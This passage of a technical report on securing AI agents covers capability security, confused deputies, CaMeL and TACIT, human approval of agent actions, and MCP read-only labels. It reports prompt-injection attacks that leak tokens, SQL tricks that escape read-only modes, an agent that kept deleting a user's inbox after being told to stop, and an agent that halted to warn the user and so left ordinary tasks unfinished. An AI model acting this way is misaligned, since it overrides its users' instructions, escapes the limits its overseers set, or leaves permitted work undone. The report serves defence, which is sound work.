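Under read-only mode and the trifecta, the support agent either keeps its customer-records tool or loses it. The tool opens every customer's record, but the ticket about the late parcel concerns only one order. The operator could instead narrow the tool so that the agent can read only that order and reply only to the customer who placed it. An attacker who takes over the agent could then steal only that order's details and send them only to that customer.

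This approach comes from capability security, a branch of operating-system research that began in the 1960s. The best-known argument for it uses a story about a compiler.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and store them in a file in the compiler's directory, SYSX, so it gave the compiler permission to write to any file there. The company also kept its billing records in SYSX.

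A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler could write to SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records. The customer had no right to change that file, and the code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

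Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer's authority covered the debugging output and Tymshare's covered the statistics, but the compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The obvious fixes didn't work. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler couldn't refuse to write there. A list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

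The support agent is in the compiler's position. Its company credential opens every customer record, but the person who wrote the ticket may see only their own. If the ticket gives a stranger's order number and the agent looks it up, the records service accepts the agent's credential and returns the order. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this failure using a set R of permitted (party, resource) pairs. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and succeeds because (agent, resource) is in R, even though (user, resource) is not. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries.

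An agent is also easier to confuse than a compiler. Tymshare's customer could choose only a file name, because the compiler's code determined what to do with it. With an agent, the text of a ticket can influence which tool the model calls, which values it passes and what it does with the result.

### Object capabilities and attenuation

Hardy's solution is to replace names with object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that carry their own access rights. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no such reference to supply, so the attack is impossible and the compiler doesn't have to check anything.

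In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. An example is a records tool that accepts any customer number and attaches the company's credential to each request. With an object capability, the support agent would instead start work on a ticket with a reference to one order, and its look-up tool would not accept customer numbers.

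The holder of a reference can also pass on a weaker version, which is called attenuation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that a holder can derive a weaker capability to delegate, but never a stronger one. Macaroons, a type of credential, implement this by letting any holder add conditions but not remove them. For example, the ticket system could start with a credential for all orders and add "only order 4471", then "only delivery status", then "only until 3 p.m."

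The same architecture limits an agent that acts for a chain of parties to the permissions they all share. AWS's rule is coarser. It gives a delegated action the lowest tier in the chain, but two agents in the same tier may have access to different records. With only the permissions shared by the company and the customer, the support agent can access only that customer's orders.

### Revoking a reference

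An operator who demotes an agent has to take permissions back, which is difficult if the agent holds unforgeable references that it can copy. Redell (1974) describes this problem in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*. Suppose program A gives program B a capability for an object, then comes to trust B less. Sending B a weaker capability doesn't help, because B still has the old one. Searching B's memory for copies is unreliable, because B may have passed some to other programs.

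A can avoid this problem by putting an intermediary, called a caretaker, between B and the object from the start. B receives only the right to call the caretaker, which holds the real capability. When A's trust in B falls, A replaces the caretaker's capability with a weaker one, and B's next request is subject to the new limit. This is a demotion in the sense used for AI agents. The limit also applies to anyone B has passed its access to, since they must go through the same caretaker. To demote two programs separately, A sets up a caretaker for each.

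Redell's reservations were that each access required an extra call and that B had to address a caretaker where it expected an ordinary object. He then designed a form of indirection with less overhead within the operating system. For AI agents, neither drawback matters much, because a model's response takes far longer than the extra call and the harness already sits between the model and its tools. AWS's gateway, which looks up an agent's tier on every call, works much like a caretaker.

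### The dispute over revocation and confinement

Many researchers nevertheless came to believe that capability systems could neither revoke access nor confine a program, that is, prevent it from passing its access to others. Miller and colleagues call both beliefs myths. Their answer on revocation is essentially Redell's. They concede that nobody can take a reference away from its holder, but the reference is to an intermediary, which stops forwarding anything once access is revoked.

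They argue that confinement is possible because references travel only along existing references. For Alice to give Bob access to Carol, Alice must already hold references to both. An operator who doesn't trust Bob can therefore make sure that no program with anything worth passing on holds a reference to Bob. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro attribute the supposed proofs that confinement is impossible to analyses that considered only the arrangement of access rights.

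In the best-known argument that capability systems cannot enforce confinement, published by W. E. Boebert in 1984, a program at a low security level writes one of its capabilities into shared memory. A program at a higher level reads the capability and uses it to send secrets to the lower level. Miller and colleagues accept that this works if capabilities are ordinary strings of bits. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to read a memory segment does not include permission to take capabilities from it.

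The paper drew objections in a 2015 mailing-list thread named after it. Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz (2015) quotes, felt that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each complaint with an extension to the capability model. Gutmann (2015) replied that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" all sorts of myths, whether or not the solutions work in practice. The objections are weak on revocation, because the intermediary is built from ordinary capabilities, and working systems such as KeyKOS and EROS included it. Leichter's objection is stronger on confinement, which depends on how a system stores its references.

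That condition is important for language models because everything in a prompt is text. If the support agent accesses an order through a secret link or token in its prompt, a prompt injection can make the model copy that secret into a reply, much as in Boebert's attack. The harness should keep the real credential and give the model a label, such as "this order", that is useless anywhere else.

### CaMeL

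CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides an agent's work between two models. A planner turns the user's request into a short program without reading any untrusted content. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts values, such as a date or an address. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security policies to the tool calls. An instruction hidden in an email can corrupt a value but can't add a step to the program.

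*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* compares its own system, TACIT, with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected instructions are meant to divert agents from everyday tasks. The table shows the share of user tasks completed with two 2025 models that have since been superseded.

| Task domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
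| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Both systems stopped all 963 attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and all but one with o4-mini. Their task results vary much more. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes their results as comparable, but with o4-mini, CaMeL completed 28 percentage points more of the workspace tasks than the other system. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed almost no travel tasks.

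CaMeL's interpreter can track a value only inside the program. It loses the record of the value's origin once the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. CaMeL also restricts programs to a subset of Python without user-defined or recursive functions.

### Checking the agent's code before it runs

TACIT moves the check to a compiler. The agent writes its actions as a program in Scala 3, a language that can record in each function's type which object capabilities it uses. Data from a protected folder arrives in a wrapper named `Classified`. The agent can process the wrapped data only with pure functions, which use no capabilities and so cannot write a file, contact a server or print.

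Suppose the agent has a confidential contract, stored in a wrapper. A function that counts the contract's words is pure, so the compiler accepts it, and the count is also wrapped. A function that copies the contract to a public file needs a capability for that file, which appears in the function's type, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the contents go to the user on a separate channel, and the model receives only asterisks. To summarise the contract, the agent sends it to a second, trusted model, whose answer is also wrapped.

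Permissions are temporary. The agent receives access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to save that access for use after the block ends.

The researchers tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, running each model through 131 trials. In 120 trials, they combined an ordinary task with an injection. In the other 11, the user asked for secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11, including 8 in which the user made the malicious request. The wrapper works against a hostile user because the compiler applies the same rule regardless of who asked for the program.

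This protection did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83% without it, although the researchers suspect that time limits and Sonnet's tendency to stop and warn the user reduced the second figure. On simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way.

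TACIT doesn't prevent wrong answers. A program can also leak a little information through timing, for example by running longer when a secret has a certain value. If the agent is allowed to start outside programs, the compiler can't control what those programs do.

### Permissions for one task

An operator can get much of the benefit without a special language. In Silverlock's Agent Access Model, permissions belong to a single task. Its example is a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a finance channel. Someone writes a template for the job once, listing the report, the ledgers, the channel and an operation for contacting the processor's support desk. At the start of each run, the system limits the job to permissions that are in the template and that both the agent service and whoever started the job already have. Nothing can raise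 that limit during the run.

The run also gets its own credential, which expires when the task ends and works only together with a key that the harness stores and never shows to the model.

The agent cannot write freely to the finance channel. Trusted code checks its result against a fixed format of statuses and totals, with no field for free text, then stores the result and returns an identifier. The posting tool accepts only that identifier. In Silverlock's example, a ledger entry contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case at the processor. The template included the support operation, but the system removed it before the agent saw any protected data, and the summary has no field that could hold an account history.

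Silverlock presents a reference architecture and reports no measurements. He writes that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, an output format that allows too much, or any path that bypasses the checks.

### A reader with three possible answers

The support agent takes its instructions from tickets, so it still reads hostile text even when its tools are narrow. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep that text from the agent that acts. L3M is an Amazon research system that runs agents under explicit grants of permission. An agent can start another agent, but the harness refuses any request for permissions beyond the first agent's own. The researchers used Lean, a proof checker, to prove that the code has this property.

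Their example is an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. It handles a report in four steps:

1. The agent calls a small program, which fetches the page containing the report.
2. The program starts a fresh agent with no access to the project's files or the network, and gives it the page.
3. It asks this reader one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component.
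4. It converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and returns only that word. Any other reply, a crash or a timeout becomes "unclear".

An injection can take over the reader completely, but the reader has nothing to misuse and ends after the call. The attacker can influence the acting agent only through the choice among three words, which carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. In general, k calls with n possible answers each carry at most k × log₂ n bits, so 100 bug reports could pass on about 158 bits. A single free-text summary of 200 characters, at 8 bits each, could carry up to 1,600 bits, which is plenty for an instruction.

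The bound holds only if the timing of the call reveals nothing further, and it protects only agents that never open the page themselves. It limits how much the page can influence the agent, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. An attacker who wants the agent to ignore a serious bug needs only a false "no".

### The support agent with narrow permissions

With the late parcel, the operator could give the support agent a narrow version of each of its six tools.

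| Tool | Narrow version | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | This ticket, through a reader with fixed answers | Act on a wrong classification |
| Look up customer records | Delivery status of this ticket's order | Learn that order's status |
| Open web pages | The courier's status for this parcel, fetched by code | Repeat the request |
| Save notes | One field on this ticket, with fixed values | Record the wrong value |
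| Reply to customers | This customer, from a fixed set of answers | Send the wrong answer |
| Issue refunds | This order, once, up to the price paid | Refund an order that doesn't qualify |

The reader might classify a ticket as a late parcel, a damaged item, a refund request or something else. An attacker who uses an injection to change the classification gains very little, because anyone can get a ticket classified as a refund request by asking for a refund.

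Narrowing the agent's permissions doesn't remove the suspicious ticket or earlier look-ups from the prompt, so the operator also has to start a new session. Starting a new session with narrow permissions for every ticket, suspicious or not, is safer because the permissions then take effect before the model reads anything hostile.

If the model fills in the delivery date in a fixed answer, an attacker can make it write something else there, so ordinary code should copy the date from the order. The choice of answer can also leak information. With 16 possible answers, each reply reveals at most 4 bits, so a hijacked agent would need at least 14 replies to send a 16-digit card number. A limit of one reply per ticket would prevent that, and the agent doesn't need to see card numbers anyway.

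Narrow permissions also help when nobody is attacking. An agent that holds a reference to only one order can't refund a different one by mistake. Meta's Rule of Two, by comparison, does little about an agent's own errors.

### Who decides what the task needs

Ordinary code should use the sender's logged-in account to determine which order belongs to the ticket. If the agent takes the order number from the ticket's text, an attacker can choose the order, just as Tymshare's customer chose the file. A ticket that arrives by email may not be linked to a logged-in account, and a sender's address is easy to forge. In that case, the agent should not get access to any order until the customer logs in.

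CaMeL's design is also harder to apply to a support desk because its planner works from the user's request, which it assumes is trustworthy, and here the request is the ticket. The operator has to provide the plan instead, as in Silverlock's templates. A company needs only one template for each type of task, so a few dozen might cover most of a support desk's work.

Silverlock warns that policy owners may still write the templates too broadly to avoid support requests. He suggests comparing each template with the log of what agents did. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system proposes removing it, and if a refusal keeps causing legitimate work to fail, it proposes adding one. A person decides whether to make the change, which applies only to future tasks. Neither signal is conclusive, because an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat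 a forbidden request until it looks routine.

L3M likewise depends on people's choices. Eisenach and colleagues note that it enforces whatever grant a person writes, even one that gives one agent access to both private source code and any server. Narrow tools also leave some work undone. On 37 command-line tasks, L3M solved 42% within three attempts when the agent had a general shell, and 27% when it had only tools whose effects the system could undo or had bounded in advance.

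Some tasks have no single correct scope because they serve people with different permissions. Silverlock gives the example of an agent in a shared channel that reads revenue data for Alice and then gets a question from Bob, who is not allowed to see that data. Limiting the agent to what both are allowed to see makes it less useful to Alice. Silverlock does not believe anyone can yet solve this problem from end to end. A support desk has the same problem when two parties to a dispute, such as a buyer and a seller, write in the same ticket.

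### When the permitted object is the target

Even a perfectly chosen scope may leave the agent with the permissions an attacker wants. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which describes a system of narrow permissions for agents that delegate work, includes a proof that a monitor cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders if it checks only which destinations the agent uses, and not what it sends or how much. A customer's inbox is such a destination, so the support agent needs the fixed set of answers as well as the fixed recipient, because only the fixed answers restrict what it can send.

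TACIT's one failure on AgentDojo was of this type. A user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Every step was within the agent's permissions, because it was allowed to show public reviews to the user. The same could happen at the support desk if the agent passed parts of a ticket on to staff.

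Refunds are the hardest case. A customer who falsely reports a parcel missing wants a refund for this order, at the price paid, to their own card, and the narrow permission allows this. The operator can't narrow it further without also blocking honest refunds. The operator could have code check that the courier's record shows the parcel as lost, but these records are sometimes wrong, and someone then has to decide whether to believe the customer.

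## The case for stopping the agent or asking a person before each action

An operator could let the agent keep all six tools but require an employee to approve every action, including disputed refunds. A more cautious operator would stop the agent altogether. Neither operator trusts the agent to run even a small set of tools automatically.

### Stopping everything

An operator can stop an agent without knowing what went wrong, but has to know roughly what went wrong to choose a reduced mode. If an attacker may have taken over the agent, the operator may not know, and can't rely on the agent's own account of events.

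The stop has to work even if the model does not follow instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. The gateway that enforces AWS's tiers also has an emergency stop. A single deny-all policy makes the gateway refuse every tool call, typically within seconds.

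Stopping an agent at the gateway doesn't stop work that bypasses the gateway. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users who see unexpected behaviour to stop the active request, then look for background commands, other sessions and scheduled automations that are still running. They should then check which actions the agent only proposed and which it completed, because stopping the request doesn't undo completed actions. Before continuing, they should review saved approvals and connected accounts. If information may have leaked, they also need to revoke the credentials at the service that issued them, because resetting the agent's approval settings doesn't revoke them.

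The session needs to be quarantined so that investigators keep the transcript but nobody can resume the conversation, because it still contains the hostile text. Closing the window may not be enough. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. New Claude Cowork sessions started without the folder permissions users had granted earlier, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had those permissions when reopened. The researchers found no way to withdraw them inside the app. According to Microsoft, an approval given for one session in VS Code can also apply again when the user resumes that session.

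Some coding tools don't run agents in a folder the user doesn't trust, such as a stranger's code repository, whose files could contain injections. Cursor's *Agent Security* states that restricted mode "breaks AI features" and tells users to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor instead. The setting that offers restricted mode is off by default, but a company can enforce it. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that restricted mode in VS Code also disables agents. The data company Snowflake blocks chat in the editor view of its CoCo Desktop but leaves plain editing and the terminal available.

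Google and IBM keep the agent running and ask the user. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI ignores an untrusted folder's settings and prompts before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes the same rule for its coding agent, Bob. The stricter choice causes little disruption here because a person can still read the code and the agent hasn't started any work, whereas a support desk that stops its agent leaves customers waiting.

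If one suspicious ticket stops every session, an attacker can shut down the support desk by filing one. The operator could instead quarantine the session that read the ticket, and stop every session only on stronger evidence, such as a refund request from a machine the company doesn't recognise.

### What an approval covers

An operator who keeps the agent running under supervision has to decide what each approval permits. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes approvals for one exact command, any command with a given prefix, or all commands. Each approval can last for a session, a project or indefinitely.

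Suppose the support agent asks to send "We are looking into your parcel", and an employee approves the reply tool for the rest of the session. An injection later makes the agent use the same tool to send a message containing another customer's address. The harness finds the saved approval and sends the message. The employee had reviewed only the first, harmless message, but the approval covered anything the attacker might write during that session.

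Snowflake never lets users pre-approve the browser tool that runs code in a web page, because a hostile page could use it to take data after a harmless first call. Snowflake may also ask again about stored procedures, which are programs saved in a database, because the agent can't always determine what they do.

Approving one specific call avoids the problem if the harness runs exactly what the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying the approval to the actual tool, file and recipient, and checking again whenever an argument changes. An approval to refund $40 for order 4471 would then not cover a different order or amount.

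Products don't always ask when users expect them to. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for a tool, and Claude still created an email draft without asking. Users also turn off prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

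### Whether people notice harmful requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

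The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes didn't change during it.

Participants in Yan's study, who had no software background, did much better. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average. The prompts described each action in plain language, and a reviewer who saw 18 requests had little time to get bored. Even so, about a third of the group let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require.

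Reviewers' habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code on GitHub. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. They consider habit the likelier explanation because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less.

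A person who isn't expecting an attack may miss it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. When a general disclaimer was the only warning, participants reported something odd in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious raised this to 25%. People with technical expertise did no better than the others. Li and colleagues think they checked the quality of the agent's work and took the process behind it for granted.

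### Text shaped by the attacker

An attacker who controls the agent through an injection can also control the explanation that the approver reads. The support agent might request a refund with the note "Parcel confirmed lost, customer verified by phone", when neither claim is true. Microsoft advises users to check the actual commands, addresses and accounts, not only the agent's explanation.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a person to take over, or ends the run if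 nobody is there.

In the experiment with paid testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. It still missed 7% of a set of attacks that the safety firm Apollo Research designed to get past it. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A tool call can also have a harmful effect that isn't visible in its arguments, even when they are accurate. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

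The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each group of 20 people judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
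| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Given the size of the groups, the further gain from the statement of effect could be due to chance. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads in the statement that the attachment contains data from the raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement comes from a monitor that records which files the agent used to make other files, so the agent can't choose its wording. But the monitor missed about a tenth of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer who relies on it would get no warning of those.

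The same monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this reduced attack runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting code block clear violations and asking a person when the monitor lacks evidence.

### Asking less often

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

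The subject of the prompt may matter more. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must have been turned down over taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan, but the rejections show that people read plans.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permissions. They recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone. They also advise against turning repeated approvals into a standing permission, because the user may simply be tired. A user should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, an employee who refuses to let the support agent email a customer's records to an outside address probably doesn't want it to upload them either.

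### The support desk under each rule

Under the stricter rule, the operator quarantines the session that read the suspicious ticket, and an employee answers the question about the late parcel. Someone checks the saved notes before any new session loads them. If an attacker appears to have copied the agent's credentials, the operator also blocks every tool call at the gateway and revokes the agent's access to the customer records and the payment service. Recovering refunds that the agent has already issued is a separate task and may not be possible.

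If the desk handles 200 tickets a day and each needs four tool calls, an employee who had to approve every action would face 800 prompts. At 33 seconds each, the median time with the statement of effect, the prompts would take more than seven hours, and Anthropic's results suggest that the employee's attention would fade long before the end. By comparison, twenty refund requests would take 11 minutes.

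The operator could therefore rely on narrow permissions for routine actions, and ask an employee only about disputed refunds and any reply to the suspicious ticket. For a reply, the employee needs to see the recipient and the whole message, because the agent's prompt may contain other customers' details, which the reply could leak. For a refund, ordinary code should fill in the order, the amount, the card and the courier's record, and warn that the company may not get the money back. The employee should also see the customer's message, marked as a claim, because they have to decide whether to believe it.

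## Whether read-only tools only read

Read-only mode works only if someone has sorted the agent's tools correctly into reads and writes. The sorting also matters when a person must approve each action, because an operator who wants fewer prompts usually starts by exempting reads. If the support agent's look-up tool is treated as a read but can also change a customer's record, neither rule protects the record.

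### Safe requests on the web

Web developers have relied on a similar division for decades. A browser normally sends a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit a form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning that the client does not request or expect any change on the server. This classification is meant to let search engines crawl links and browsers fetch them in advance without causing harm.

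The definition covers only what the client asks for, and a server may still do more. The standard gives the examples of a server that logs every request and an advertisement that costs the advertiser money when someone clicks it. Both requests count as safe because the client didn't ask for the extra effect and isn't accountable for it. Site owners must block actions such as deletion when they arrive as GET requests, but nothing in the protocol enforces this.

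In May 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the links on a page before the user clicked them. Many web applications used ordinary links for actions such as "delete". The accelerator's requests included the user's login, so the applications carried out the deletions. Confirmation boxes didn't prevent this, because they appeared only when a person clicked. 37signals, which made an online organiser called Backpack, warned other developers about the problem.

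The accelerator had followed the rule and the applications had broken it, but users still lost data. The support agent's web tool could do similar damage by opening an emailed link that cancels an order. It could do this without a login, because such links often contain a secret code that identifies the customer. Reading a ticket can also have a side effect. If the help desk marks a ticket as read when the agent opens it, a colleague who looks only at unread tickets may never see it.

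### The four MCP hints

MCP lets a tool's supplier give more detail than the web's division of methods into safe and unsafe. The supplier can attach four labels to each tool, and the standard defines what a client, the program that connects the agent to the tool, should assume when a label is missing.

| Label | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
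| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, can it destroy as well as add? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Can the agent safely repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside parties? | Yes |

Suppliers set these labels themselves, so the MCP specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers" (quoted in *When Neither Side Confirms*, 2026). According to the Model Context Protocol blog, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked during the proposal's review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers altogether. The final version lets each client decide how much weight to give the labels. In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. The blog recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever an operator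 needs a guarantee.

Many suppliers never set the labels. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the tool lists of all the remote servers they could reach in the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. Of 98,291 tools, 26.0% had no labels. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four labels on each. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share rises to 47.2%. In the smaller random sample in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no labels, and each server labelled either all of its tools or none.

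Because so many labels are missing, a strict read-only mode may hide tools the agent needs, and a frustrated operator may relax the default. The existing labels may come more from a template than from a judgment about each tool. The most common combination in the census marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, repeatable and open to outside parties. It covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when the dominant publisher is excluded.

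### Comparing descriptions with code

Trofimov and Novikov recorded what suppliers declare and did not call any tools. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, examined the code instead. They collected 10,240 MCP servers from online marketplaces and compared each server's documentation with its program in three steps:

1. A parser extracted the functions from the code and traced which function calls which, starting from the entry points.
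2. A language model summarised what each chain of functions does and, separately, what the server's documentation claims.
3. The researchers converted both sets of summaries into vectors, which represent their meaning as numbers, and measured how much of the code's functionality the documentation covered.

They ignored features that the documentation promised and the code lacked, because their concern was functions that the supplier had not disclosed.

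| Share of functionality that the documentation covers | Servers | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80–100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40–80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The researchers consider the servers in the last two rows, 13.6% of the total, a security concern. One server's documentation described read-only access to GitHub, but the server also contained a function that modifies user information. Another server, which gave access to a brokerage, had functions for placing and cancelling orders that its documentation left out.

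A server's popularity only partly predicted how completely it was documented. Coverage fell below 40% for 3.5% of the servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, and for none of the 19 servers with at least 10,000. But only four of those 19 had complete documentation, compared with more than half of the least popular servers, probably because larger projects have more features to document.

The 13.6% figure counts any undisclosed function, so it is not the share of read-only tools that write. Some undisclosed writes are also trivial, as in the researchers' invented example of a tool that looks up a user's profile and updates the time of last access. The comparison covers whole servers, so a mismatch can come from a hidden write inside a tool labelled as a read, or from an additional tool that the operator would notice on the tool list. The researchers give no error rate for their method, which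 depends on a language model summarising code correctly. Their result still shows that documentation is a poor basis for deciding which servers a demoted agent may keep.

### Read-only modes for databases

An auditor with enough time could read the code of a tool that does one fixed thing and find out whether it writes. That doesn't work for a tool that accepts database queries, because whether it reads or writes depends on the query the model sends. The tool's supplier has to add a read-only mode that allows some queries and blocks others.

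Anthropic's reference MCP server for the PostgreSQL database ran the model's queries inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL itself refuses any write. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server passed each query on as a single string, and the database driver accepted several commands in one string. A query could therefore begin by closing the transaction, and the commands that followed ran with all the rights of the server's database account. The agent could thus end the read-only restriction itself, just as Gemini CLI can leave its planning mode in unattended runs.

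The flaw was in the first release, in November 2024, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day. The packaged version that most people install never received the correction, and in August 2025 people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

The security firm TrendAI used the flaw against an agent much like the one in this report's example. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a simulation in which the agent reads tickets from a PostgreSQL database through the supposedly read-only server. The same database contains login tokens and a table of comments that customers can see. The attacker submitted a ticket with instructions, worded like an internal procedure, to look up the tokens and add them to the ticket's comments. The agent did so with two tool calls, and the attacker could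 then read the tokens by opening the ticket. In the Supabase case that Willison recounted, a read-only setting would have blocked the theft. TrendAI's agent had such a setting, but the server still allowed the write that exposed the tokens. Docker removed its copy of the server, which had more than 100,000 downloads, after TrendAI reported it in January 2026.

Other servers try to detect writes from the text of the query, and some check very little of it. One accepted any query that started with SELECT, the SQL command for reading, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*. That check lets through anything after the first statement, as well as reads that call built-in database functions, which can do far more than fetch rows. The read-only tool in ProxySQL, a program between applications and their databases, checked the first word and searched the rest for a list of forbidden terms. Sawicki, in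 *CVE-2026-48774*, describes bypassing it with a harmless first statement followed by one that renamed a table. The tool returned only the first statement's result, so anyone reading its output would have seen an ordinary successful query.

A longer list of forbidden terms helps only until someone finds a term that its writer forgot. In September 2026, AWS disclosed three flaws of this general kind in its own open-source servers:

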